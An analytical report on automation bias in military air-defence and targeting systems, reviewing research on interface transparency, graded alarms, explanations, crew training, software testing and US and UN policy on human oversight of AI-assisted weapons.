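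Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission the software recommended one plan and offered a backup. In three of every eight missions the recommended plan was wrong because the software lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Participants performed better when the display showed more of the software's reasoning and uncertainty, without taking longer or having a higher workload.

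That set-up favours transparency, because the participants had the missing fact and only needed to see that the plan ignored it. If the display describes a route as avoiding a battery on the north pier, an operator who has just read that the battery moved can easily see the error. By contrast, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had almost no other information to compare with the machine's reasons.

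Transparency may also work less well when people are busy. *Do Concurrent Task Demands Impact the Benefit of Automation Transparency?* (Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft, 2023) used a similar vehicle task. When participants had nothing else to do, a more transparent display helped them tell good advice from bad. When they had a second task, the same display made them faster, more trusting and more inclined to agree with the machine. They may have seen that the machine gave reasons and assumed it was competent, without having time to read them. This second result is more worrying for military use, because an air-defence operator nearly always has a second task.

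In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir found across 17 experiments that transparency generally had a positive effect, often without adding workload. Results varied with the task and with how closely designers had integrated the transparency information into the main display.

### Showing how uncertain the machine is

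Operators may trust a weak label as much as a strong one if the screen shows both in the same way. The most relevant test is Wang, Jamieson and Hollands's *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), because its aid had the same weakness as IFF. The aid recognised friendly soldiers with working transponders but labelled everyone else "unknown", including friendly soldiers whose transponders had failed. Half of the 24 participants were told how reliable the aid was, and when the reliability changed, they adjusted their readiness to treat a target as hostile more appropriately than the other half did.

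A machine's average reliability doesn't show which of its labels are doubtful. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), thirty instructor pilots flew a simulator with an aid that diagnosed whether ice had formed on the wing or the tail, two conditions that call for nearly opposite responses. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others could see a constantly updated figure for its confidence in its diagnosis. Pilots with the updated figure stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

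In *Transparency Improves the Accuracy of Automation Use, but Automation Confidence Information Does Not* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested a coarser confidence display, which told some participants whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These participants rejected more of the low-confidence advice, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and overall they did no better than people without the labels. Showing more of the software's reasoning did improve decisions, and unlike a confidence label, it gives an analyst something to check.

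Uncertainty displays also take attention. *Automation Transparency* (2019), a driving-simulator study by Kunze and colleagues, found that showing drivers an automated car's uncertainty helped them take over more safely but raised their workload and made them worse at a second task.

Showing an image recogniser's raw confidence score may do harm, because the recogniser can label a combine harvester a missile launcher with 98 percent confidence. The interface should instead show how often such labels have been right in similar conditions, or "no test results for snow" if the recogniser has not been tested in snow. The accuracy figure requires earlier tests in those conditions, and both messages require software that can detect conditions such as snow.

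### Graded alarms

When most alarms are false, people respond slowly or stop responding. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more real threats. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, keeps the threshold low and uses two or more levels of warning to show how likely a threat is.

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are real threats, and it raises 99 alarms, 9 of them correct. With a single alarm, the crew has 99 identical warnings and about a 9 percent chance that any one is right. The same detector could divide them into two levels:

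| Alarm | Real threats | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single level | 9 | 90 | 9 percent |
| Graded: "warning" | 7 | 7 | 50 percent |
| Graded: "caution" | 2 | 83 | 2 percent |

The crew can now check the 14 warnings immediately and look at the cautions when there is time. The detector is no more accurate, but the crew looks first where its attention is most useful. However, the two threats labelled "caution" will probably wait longer than they would have with a single alarm, and a crew that learns that cautions are nearly always false may stop checking them.

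In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded and single-level alarms while participants also worked on another task. People with graded alarms trusted the system more and did better at both tasks. They did best when they could also check an alarm against the raw data. With single-level alarms, checking improved people's responses to alarms but worsened their performance on the other task, apparently because nothing indicated which alarms were worth checking.

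### Asking for the operator's judgement first

People who see a machine's label before they look at the picture may search only for signs that it is right. Designers can hide the label until the operator has recorded an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two others, which made participants wait for the advice or request it. The 199 participants chose which ingredients to replace in meals, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those using the three designs followed wrong advice less often than those who got advice with an explanation. But participants disliked the designs that protected them most, so a unit under pressure may well switch them off.

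Asking people for a judgement before they see the AI's advice can also make them less willing to change their minds. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who first had to record a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording the provisional answer did not make them slower.

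The military experiments show that answering before seeing the machine's advice is weak protection by itself. Participants in the drone and West Point experiments all answered first, but those in the drone study still changed their answers to match the robot's most of the time when the two differed. No one in either study saw the machine's answer first, so the experiments can't show how much worse people would have done in that order.

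For planned strikes, the added time is modest. One extra minute for each of 1,000 targets a day comes to about 17 hours of staff time, or roughly two people's shifts. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide doesn't have time for this step. A targeting office that considers 17 hours too much could hide the label on a random tenth of images. That would protect only those images, but commanders would learn where people and software tend to disagree, which they can't learn if every analyst sees the label first.

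### Explanations

Explanations can make an AI's bad advice more persuasive, even though they are supposed to help people spot it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. *Exploring Automation Bias in Human-AI Collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Making people verify the output seemed more promising.

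If Patriot had explained its label in the 2003 Tornado case, for example, the explanation might have been "descending towards the battery, matches missile profile, no IFF reply". Each part would have been true, and an already worried crew would have had three reasons to fire.

Explanations can help people catch machine errors when they are easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 participants, who followed wrong advice less often when checking the explanation took much less effort than doing the task themselves. One task was to find the way out of a maze. Tracing a path drawn through a hard maze takes much less work than finding one, and lets people see whether the path crosses a wall.

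A recogniser could outline the part of a vehicle that it identified as a launch tube. An analyst who looks there and sees a water tank can reject the label in seconds. A system's written explanation of why a militia commander probably moved his tanks is much harder to check, because the analyst would have to repeat the research.

Designers can also show the evidence against a label. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, the US Navy paid for research on how officers make tactical decisions under stress. *Implications of Decision-Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1998) describes one product of that research, a display that graphed a track's altitude history and listed the evidence for and against each possible identity, along with the assumptions an officer would need to make. In simulated air-defence scenarios, experienced Navy officers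 using the display identified more of the critical contacts early, took more defensive action against imminent threats and spent less time asking each other what was going on. The researchers tested all of the display's parts together, so the results don't show how much the list of contrary evidence contributed.

### Marking the age and source of each item

A screen should show separately when someone last reviewed a record and when anyone last observed what the building was used for, because a recent review date can make old evidence look current. Reviewers had confirmed the military label on the school in Minab several times, and each review would presumably have given the record a recent date. "Reviewed 2025, use last observed 2014" (an invented example) would show that the review had added no new evidence.

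Marking each item's source can keep people from counting one piece of evidence several times. If a report, its summary and a briefing all depend on one informant, the screen could group them under "one source". On the Vincennes, labeling the F-14 tag "entered by operator" would have shown the commanders that Aegis hadn't made the identification itself.

Simply showing people how old the information is may backfire, however. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a convoy with help from a route-planning program that was right 66 percent of the time. Giving participants the program's reasons reduced automation bias and improved their decisions. Another group saw both the reasons and the age of the information behind each suggestion. That group did worse and showed more automation bias than the group that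 saw only the reasons.

One likely reason is that the age alone was ambiguous. A participant who reads that a threat report is four hours old still has to work out whether the threat has gone. The software can help by flagging an item only when its age matters. If a crew can accept an error of up to one kilometre, the position of a jet travelling at 300 knots is too old after 6.5 seconds, while that of a ship travelling at 20 knots is usable for more than a minute and a half. For a building, the limit might be a year, and someone would have to set it by judgement because it can't be calculated from a speed.

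### Announcing failed sensors and mode changes

A fault indicator is meant to keep people from treating data from broken equipment as meaningful. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners that lacked a working one crashed in 2018 and 2019. According to War on the Rocks's *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow sent false readings, and the flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Each plane had two such sensors, and Boeing had meant a "disagree" alert to appear when their readings differed. By mistake, the alert worked only on planes with an optional indicator, which neither of the crashed planes had. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the first crash.

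Comparing two sensors is a good way to find a fault, but a system may have only one, or both may fail together. A ship's system can also test itself by querying an aircraft known to be friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter. If the helicopter's transponder is on and no reply appears, something is wrong. However, the extra transmissions may help an enemy locate the ship.

A simpler measure is to show when the system last worked. A line that reads "last friendly reply received 38 minutes ago" would alert a crew even if the software hadn't detected a fault. With an ordinary fault light, the crew has to assume that no light means no fault, which is wrong if the light has failed or wasn't designed to detect the fault that occurred.

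Mode changes are easy to miss because operators rarely look at the part of the screen that shows them. *Good Vibrations* (Sklar and Sarter, 1999) tested a device that vibrated when the automation changed mode without a command. Pilots who wore it in a simulator noticed more changes, and noticed them faster, than pilots who had only visual signals, and the vibration did not interfere with their other visual tasks. A vibration indicates only that something has changed, so the screen still has to show what the system will do next. For the Patriot officer near Karbala, the message "Launchers will fire when set to ready" would have been much more useful than the name of a mode.

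Intermittent faults are harder to announce. With eleven IFF failures a day, as on the Gettysburg, a loud alarm for each one would soon become a nuisance. A permanent line showing the number of failures in the past day would be less irritating, and the next watch would see it even if nobody mentioned the problem at handover. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), St. John, Smallman and Manes tested ways to help people monitoring a simulated naval airspace catch up after an interruption. An automatic list of important changes was more useful than a fast replay of what they had missed.

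Better indicators may also make crews less careful. War on the Rocks cites research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. A crew that depends on a fault indicator might similarly stop making its own checks.

### Making a warning hard to dismiss

Most of the evidence on ignored warnings comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of these alerts. Many overrides were reasonable because the alert didn't apply to the patient, but doctors who constantly dismiss alerts can easily dismiss an important one.

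*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom et al., 2010) reports a randomised trial of an alert that was nearly impossible to bypass. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic and a blood thinner that are dangerous together. Clinicians dropped the order after 57 percent of these alerts, compared with 14 percent in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

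The military equivalent of those four patients is a crew that can't fire at a real missile because a dialogue box blocks them. A hard stop is therefore a poor choice for self-defence but much better for strikes on fixed buildings chosen in advance. A less drastic design lets the person continue after giving a reason. But senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings on Iranian target records before the Minab strike to save time, and they could just as easily have typed "operational urgency" 600 times. Asking for a fact works better than asking for a justification. If the form requires the date of the newest image someone has examined, the officer must either find an image or enter something false.

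If each form takes two minutes, 600 forms take 20 hours of staff time. Reserving the form for records with a specific sign of change, such as a new wall, would take far less time and make each warning more credible, but it would miss buildings whose use changed without any visible sign.

### What the Pentagon requires of an interface

American policy already requires some of these features. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets three requirements for the interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons:

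- Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, for instance because it shows clearly which actions they must take and which the system will take.
- It must give transparent feedback on the system's status.
- It must provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions.

A launcher that fires when an officer only meant to prepare it would seem to fail the first requirement, and a screen that shows "no reply" when the IFF equipment is broken would seem to fail the second. But the directive sets no measurable standard, such as the share of trained operators who must notice a failed sensor within ten seconds, so a programme manager can argue that almost any status light is transparent feedback.

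Three senior officials must confirm that certain autonomous weapons meet these requirements before forces receive them. That review doesn't cover semi-autonomous weapons, or supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks. Patriot and Aegis are probably exempt from the review, but the interface requirements still apply to them. The requirements may not apply to Maven, since it isn't a weapon. Just Security points out that autonomy may increasingly lie in a network of connected platforms instead of in any one weapon.

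The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for a revision, which passed in early September. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, though one may exist unannounced. The memorandum also orders a yearly review and calls for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but it doesn't mention interfaces.

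Congress may extend the rules to planning software. The Senate's draft defence bill would require human judgment when the military plans attacks with AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A House subcommittee is looking at AI used for "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That wording would cover a platform like Maven much more clearly than the directive does.

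### Redesigning the screen for an unidentified aircraft

Suppose a cruiser is guarding an aircraft carrier at night. Its IFF equipment stopped receiving replies at 22:41, as the Gettysburg's sometimes did, and its data link failed at 23:16. At 23:20 the radar shows an aircraft 12 nautical miles from the carrier, descending and approaching at 300 knots, less than two and a half minutes away. It is a friendly jet returning, but nobody on the cruiser knows that. The table shows an invented screen before and after a redesign.

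| Part of the screen | Before | After | Error it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | No reply | Not receiving. Last friendly reply from any aircraft: 22:41 | Treating a missing reply as evidence of an enemy |
| Identity | Assumed hostile | Unidentified. Flight path fits a missile or a returning jet | Mistaking a default label for a finding |
| Altitude | 4,000 feet | 4,000 feet, down 1,500 in the past minute; measured 1 second ago | Misremembering or mishearing the trend |
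| Data link | Blank | Down since 23:16. A friendly jet was then 20 miles from this track's present position | Forgetting that a friendly aircraft is still in the air |
| Weapon mode | Ready | Will not fire unless you order it | Giving an order that does more than intended |
| Advice | Engage | Call the carrier's approach controllers. About 90 seconds left to decide | Firing without using an independent source |
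| Fire control | One press | Asks for the carrier's answer: "not ours", "no answer" or "no time to ask" | Firing out of habit |

The IFF line probably matters most. If the starting odds are 20 to 1 in favour of a jet, as in the Gettysburg example, a missing reply on working equipment would raise the probability of a missile from 5 to 83 percent. If the receiver is dead, silence is equally likely from a jet and a missile, so the probability stays at 5 percent. The crew cannot tell from the old screen that the lower figure is correct.

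The data-link line relies on simple arithmetic. An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers 20 nautical miles in four minutes, so the jet last reported at 23:16 could be the one on the radar now. This doesn't prove that they are the same aircraft, but it gives the crew a specific question to ask the carrier. The altitude trend is less useful here, because a jet on approach and an anti-ship missile can both descend towards a carrier. It would have been far more useful on the Vincennes, because the aircraft the ship shot down was climbing.

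The redesign has drawbacks. Seven longer entries for every track would give the crew too much to read, so the full panel should open only for a track that someone has selected or that the system recommends engaging. The countdown could hurry people into firing, and it would be dangerous if the software overestimated the time left. An old "last friendly reply" could mean either that no friendly aircraft have flown nearby for a while or that the receiver is broken, so the system would still need to query a known friendly aircraft now and then to tell which.

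If the aircraft were a missile, a call to the carrier might take 15 of the 90 seconds, and the crew must still be able to fire. The last question therefore includes the answer "no time to ask", which takes one press. Some crews would learn to press it every time, but the ship's log would at least record this. A commander who found "no time to ask" beside engagements with a minute to spare would know that the question wasn't working.

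## Training, procedures and testing

An on-screen warning that the IFF receiver has failed is only useful if the crew knows what to do next, which depends on training and standing orders. The US Army and Navy made different choices about both for two similar air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a Navy commander, says the Pentagon considered building one system for both services in the late 1960s but decided that a fully common system wasn't practical.

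### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

Kahn and colleagues use the two systems to argue that an organisation's rules can create automation bias. Although the systems can do much the same things, the Army favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy favoured decisions made by people.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual way to engage | Automatic mode, the default in Army guidance from 2002 | A person approves, and a keyed switch can block all launches |
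| Identifying a track | Crews learned to trust the system's label | Several qualified sailors take part, even in automatic modes |
| Training | Rote drills that rewarded a fast reaction | A "never-ending process", with warnings that IFF may fail |
| Aircraft shot down by mistake | A Tornado and an F/A-18 in 2003 | Iran Air 655 in 1988, an F/A-18F in 2024 |

Aegis crews also write some of the system's rules. Before a deployment they enter "doctrine statements", if-then rules that sort tracks by features such as speed, altitude and IFF reply. They are supposed to update these rules when the ship moves to a new region. This lets crews fit the criteria to the local threat, which nobody had done for the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado.

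Rules that are sensible separately can be dangerous together. Suppose one rule labels any aircraft within 30 miles hostile if the ship receives no IFF reply from it, and another recommends firing at any approaching hostile aircraft. If the ship's IFF receiver fails, Aegis will recommend shooting at a friendly jet on its way home. Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found that they distrusted the system partly because they didn't understand how their rules interacted.

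The Navy's own accidents complicate the contrast that Kahn and colleagues drew in November 2024, with the Vincennes as their example of an Aegis failure. A month later the Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet, and again people made the decision. An approval step protects against an unintended launch, such as the one near Karbala if the officer there only meant to prepare, but not against a crew that wants to fire because it believes something false. Involving more sailors in identification can help catch mistakes, but on the Vincennes it also meant that more people could repeat one.

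There were too few accidents, and the threats were too different, to show which service's approach is safer. The accidents do show that the Navy's preference for human decisions wasn't enough, because its crews also needed to know which of their sources were reliable that day.

### Why supervising takes more skill than operating

Someone supervising software that identifies aircraft has to know how to identify them, as a manual operator does, and also how the software reaches its labels and when it is likely to be wrong. The supervisor may then have to take over within seconds, despite rarely doing the task by hand. Many buyers of automated systems nevertheless expect to need operators with less skill, which Hawley calls one of the most common myths about automation.

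After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army staffed Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and shortened their training. Hawley had warned of the dangers of automated air defence in a 1992 paper, and a member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him he had predicted everything that happened.

Hawley wants crews to spend much longer on "tough cases" that stretch their understanding of the system. By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's labels, but it had not lengthened the training much. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script. Crews may therefore have learned to recognise errors like those of 2003 but not unfamiliar ones.

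His argument rests mostly on 35 years of observation, not on a comparison of crews with different training. He also doubts that training can solve the whole problem, because simulators rarely reproduce the extreme situations in which a person is most needed, and people are bad at staying alert for hours when nothing happens. He considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, longer training would reduce mistakes, but commanders should still not count on a supervisor to catch those that remain.

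### Which kinds of practice help

Crews can practise with a machine set up to give wrong outputs. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than the others, but still didn't check everything they needed to. Trainers have to choose which failures to show, and a crew that has practised with false missile tracks may not be better at noticing a missing IFF reply.

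Telling people about automation bias seems to be less effective. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that such instruction made students less likely to follow wrong advice but no less likely to miss problems the automation hadn't flagged. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that it had no effect on professional pilots. These results are a reason to be cautious about crediting lectures for the lower error rate of West Point cadets.

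Both experiments also found that two people were no better than one at catching the automation's errors. A second officer may share the first one's trust in the system. In rehearsed disagreement, that officer has to argue that the label is wrong and name the evidence that would settle the question. The crew practises this until a junior sailor can say "hold fire, that could be our jet" without worrying about being impolite. Airlines use a similar method, crew resource management, to train crews to speak up and share information. Salas, Wilson and colleagues reviewed 28 accounts of such training in *Does Crew Resource Management Training Work?* (2006). Trainees liked it, but its effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether it improved safety.

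The evidence for structured handovers is better, though it comes from hospitals. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) followed nine hospitals that taught doctors a fixed way to hand over patients, in which the incoming doctor repeats back the main points. Medical errors fell by 23 percent, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. A warship's version would list each faulty system, when it last failed and what the failure looks like on the screen, which is the information the Gettysburg's new watch needed.

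Crews should also train on the version of the system they will use. The McCain's borrowed sailors had learned on a different bridge, and a software update can change how an AI system behaves. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed in experiments that a more accurate update can make a team perform worse, because people had learned when the old version made mistakes and the new version made different ones. Some participants in UN talks on autonomous weapons wanted new training after any modification of an AI system, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Since a full course after every update would be impractical, developers could list the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and crews could practise on those.

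### When operators see the software too late

Training can't prepare a crew for a weakness that nobody has found. Ding argues that the American military finds many weaknesses too late because of how it buys software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and writes the program, and operators try it near the end. By then the basic design is too expensive to change. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that traced 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

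His clearest example is Patriot's failure to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991 and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the system so long without restarting it, a mistake that a crew in the field could have corrected.

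The history of the Aegis display supports his argument less well. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. In the mid-1970s he pushed for a display that showed how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, which might have helped the Vincennes's crew. His managers objected that the screen had little room, that operators might get too much information and that the radar might not measure changes in altitude well. His supervisor also said the Navy had never asked for it. Jaffe gave his advice early enough to use, but nobody with operational experience had the authority to insist, so the timing of feedback was only part of the problem.

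Ding's positive example is a flight-scheduling tool that Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, developed in short cycles with its users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the tool began to fail as the number of flights grew, and the team repaired it within 12 hours with the users' help. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission. A scheduling tool is also much easier to change safely during an operation than software that launches missiles.

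The accidents he examines show that late feedback can leave a known fault in place. They don't show how much the waterfall process raises the risk, because the military developed most of its software that way, including systems with no comparable accident. Frequent updates have a drawback too, because each one can invalidate some of what crews have learned about the system's mistakes.

### Handlers for AI systems

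In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes involving operators even earlier, while the AI is still learning. He models the relationship on the one between a soldier and a combat dog. The handler can't see how the dog reaches a decision, but has trained with it long enough to know when it is likely to misbehave.

An AI's handler would see its training data and the mistakes it makes during training, and would try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would decide whether conditions were suitable for using it and would be responsible for the result. A handler who had seen a recogniser mistake snow-covered rocks for vehicles, for example, would expect errors after snowfall. Afterwards, the handler would help engineers find out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining.

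This would give operators much of the knowledge that calibrated trust requires. But Wood's paper only sketches the idea without testing it, and he raises several objections himself. One AI may run on many weapons at once, so its mistakes, unlike a dog's, can spread. Handlers may also grow too attached to their machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

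Wood's reliance on the handler's "gut feelings" when there is no time to check is a harder problem. He concedes that pet owners are not always good at predicting what their animals will do, and that handlers would also need technical knowledge. A dog shows when it is nervous, but an image recogniser can give a combine harvester the same 98 percent score as a missile launcher. Handlers' feeling for the system also improves only if they learn which labels were wrong, and targeting analysts may never find out.

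The proposal would also be hard to apply to Maven, which has far too many users for each of them to take part in training it. A unit could have one handler who advises the rest, but that person would need the authority to stop the system's use. Otherwise, the handler would be taking the blame for other people's choices.

### Testing the person and the machine together

Testers have to give the whole human-machine team cases with known answers, because a recogniser's accuracy on test pictures doesn't show how many of its errors will get past an analyst. They should count both attacks on the wrong object and real threats that the team let through, since a team can avoid either kind of error by making more of the other. They also need results for the people alone and the machine alone to tell whether the combination helps.

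The table gives some conditions that such a test could include.

| Condition | What testers change | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Halve the time for each target | Wrong labels approved and right labels rejected |
| Hidden fault | Block IFF replies without an alarm | Time until someone notices, and shots at friendly aircraft before then |
| Rare targets | Show one launcher among 500 vehicles | Launchers that both the software and the analyst miss |
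| New terrain | Use scenes unlike the training pictures | Whether analysts rely on the labels less, and how many errors remain |

People get worse at finding things they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. A test in which many images contain launchers will therefore make analysts look more reliable than they are.

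Airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays they see during normal work, then telling them whether they caught each one. Targeting offices could do the same by planting wrongly labelled targets among the ones their staff review. The software would have to remove each planted target before anyone could order a strike on it.

A convincing test of whether analysts catch the machine's wrong labels needs many wrong labels. If analysts may miss no more than 1 percent of them, testers need about 300 to be 95 percent confident that the requirement is met, even if the analysts catch every one. If one label in 50 is wrong, the analysts must check 15,000 labels. At a minute per label, that takes 250 hours, or five hours each for 50 analysts. Planting errors more often would shorten the test, but the analysts would soon expect them.

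Testers also have to keep crews from guessing what is coming. In July 1988, three weeks after the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, the US General Accounting Office published a review of weapons testing that Ding cites. In the Aegis trials, threats came only from a predictable area, and aircraft leaving the range warned crews that an event was about to start, so crews could work out roughly when a threat would appear, where it would come from and what type it would be. A better trial would include long periods when nothing happens and some approaching aircraft that are friendly. Testers would run it first on prototypes, while designers can still change the system, and again after major updates.

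### International commitments and a five-second minimum

Governments have mostly addressed automation bias by promising training. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding American initiative from 2023, asks states to train people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration sets no standard that trainees must meet.

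The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a negotiating draft from the UN talks, called for realistic simulations, training for operators and commanders, and measures against unintended bias, including in data. Article 36 (2025), a group that campaigns on weapons, had argued that automation bias is a "completely different issue" from harmful bias in a system, because it threatens human control. Better data may make a recognition system's errors rarer or less biased, but it doesn't make an analyst more likely to notice them.

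In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences that have to react faster.

The group bases its proposed minimum time partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers grasp a traffic scene. Drivers understand very little in less than about three seconds and gain little more after about seven. Identifying an aircraft may take much longer, especially if it requires a radio call. The group also says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put it at about a minute, roughly twelve times the proposed minimum.

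Montgomery's paper raises the opposite objection. It opens with a fictional attack in which supersonic missiles hit an American destroyer less than five seconds after the crew sounds the alarm. The crew had set Aegis to require a person's permission to fire, and the ship's interceptors have only just left their launchers when the missiles hit. She argues that human judgment can't be the final safeguard when there is so little time, and that the military should instead work on making automated defences trustworthy. The exemption for fast defences answers her objection, but it would probably also exempt Patriot and Aegis in the situations that led to the accidents the group cites as evidence.

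The group acknowledges that time alone doesn't ensure meaningful oversight. Its second proposal, which seems more useful, would require suppliers to document what data the AI learned from, how it is known to fail and where it should not be used, all before the military signs a contract. Before sending a recogniser somewhere cold, a commander could then learn that it had never been tested in snow.

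The Senate's draft defence bill uses a more flexible standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Commanders could adapt it to a missile attack or a planned strike, but they could also decide that 20 seconds per target was appropriate.
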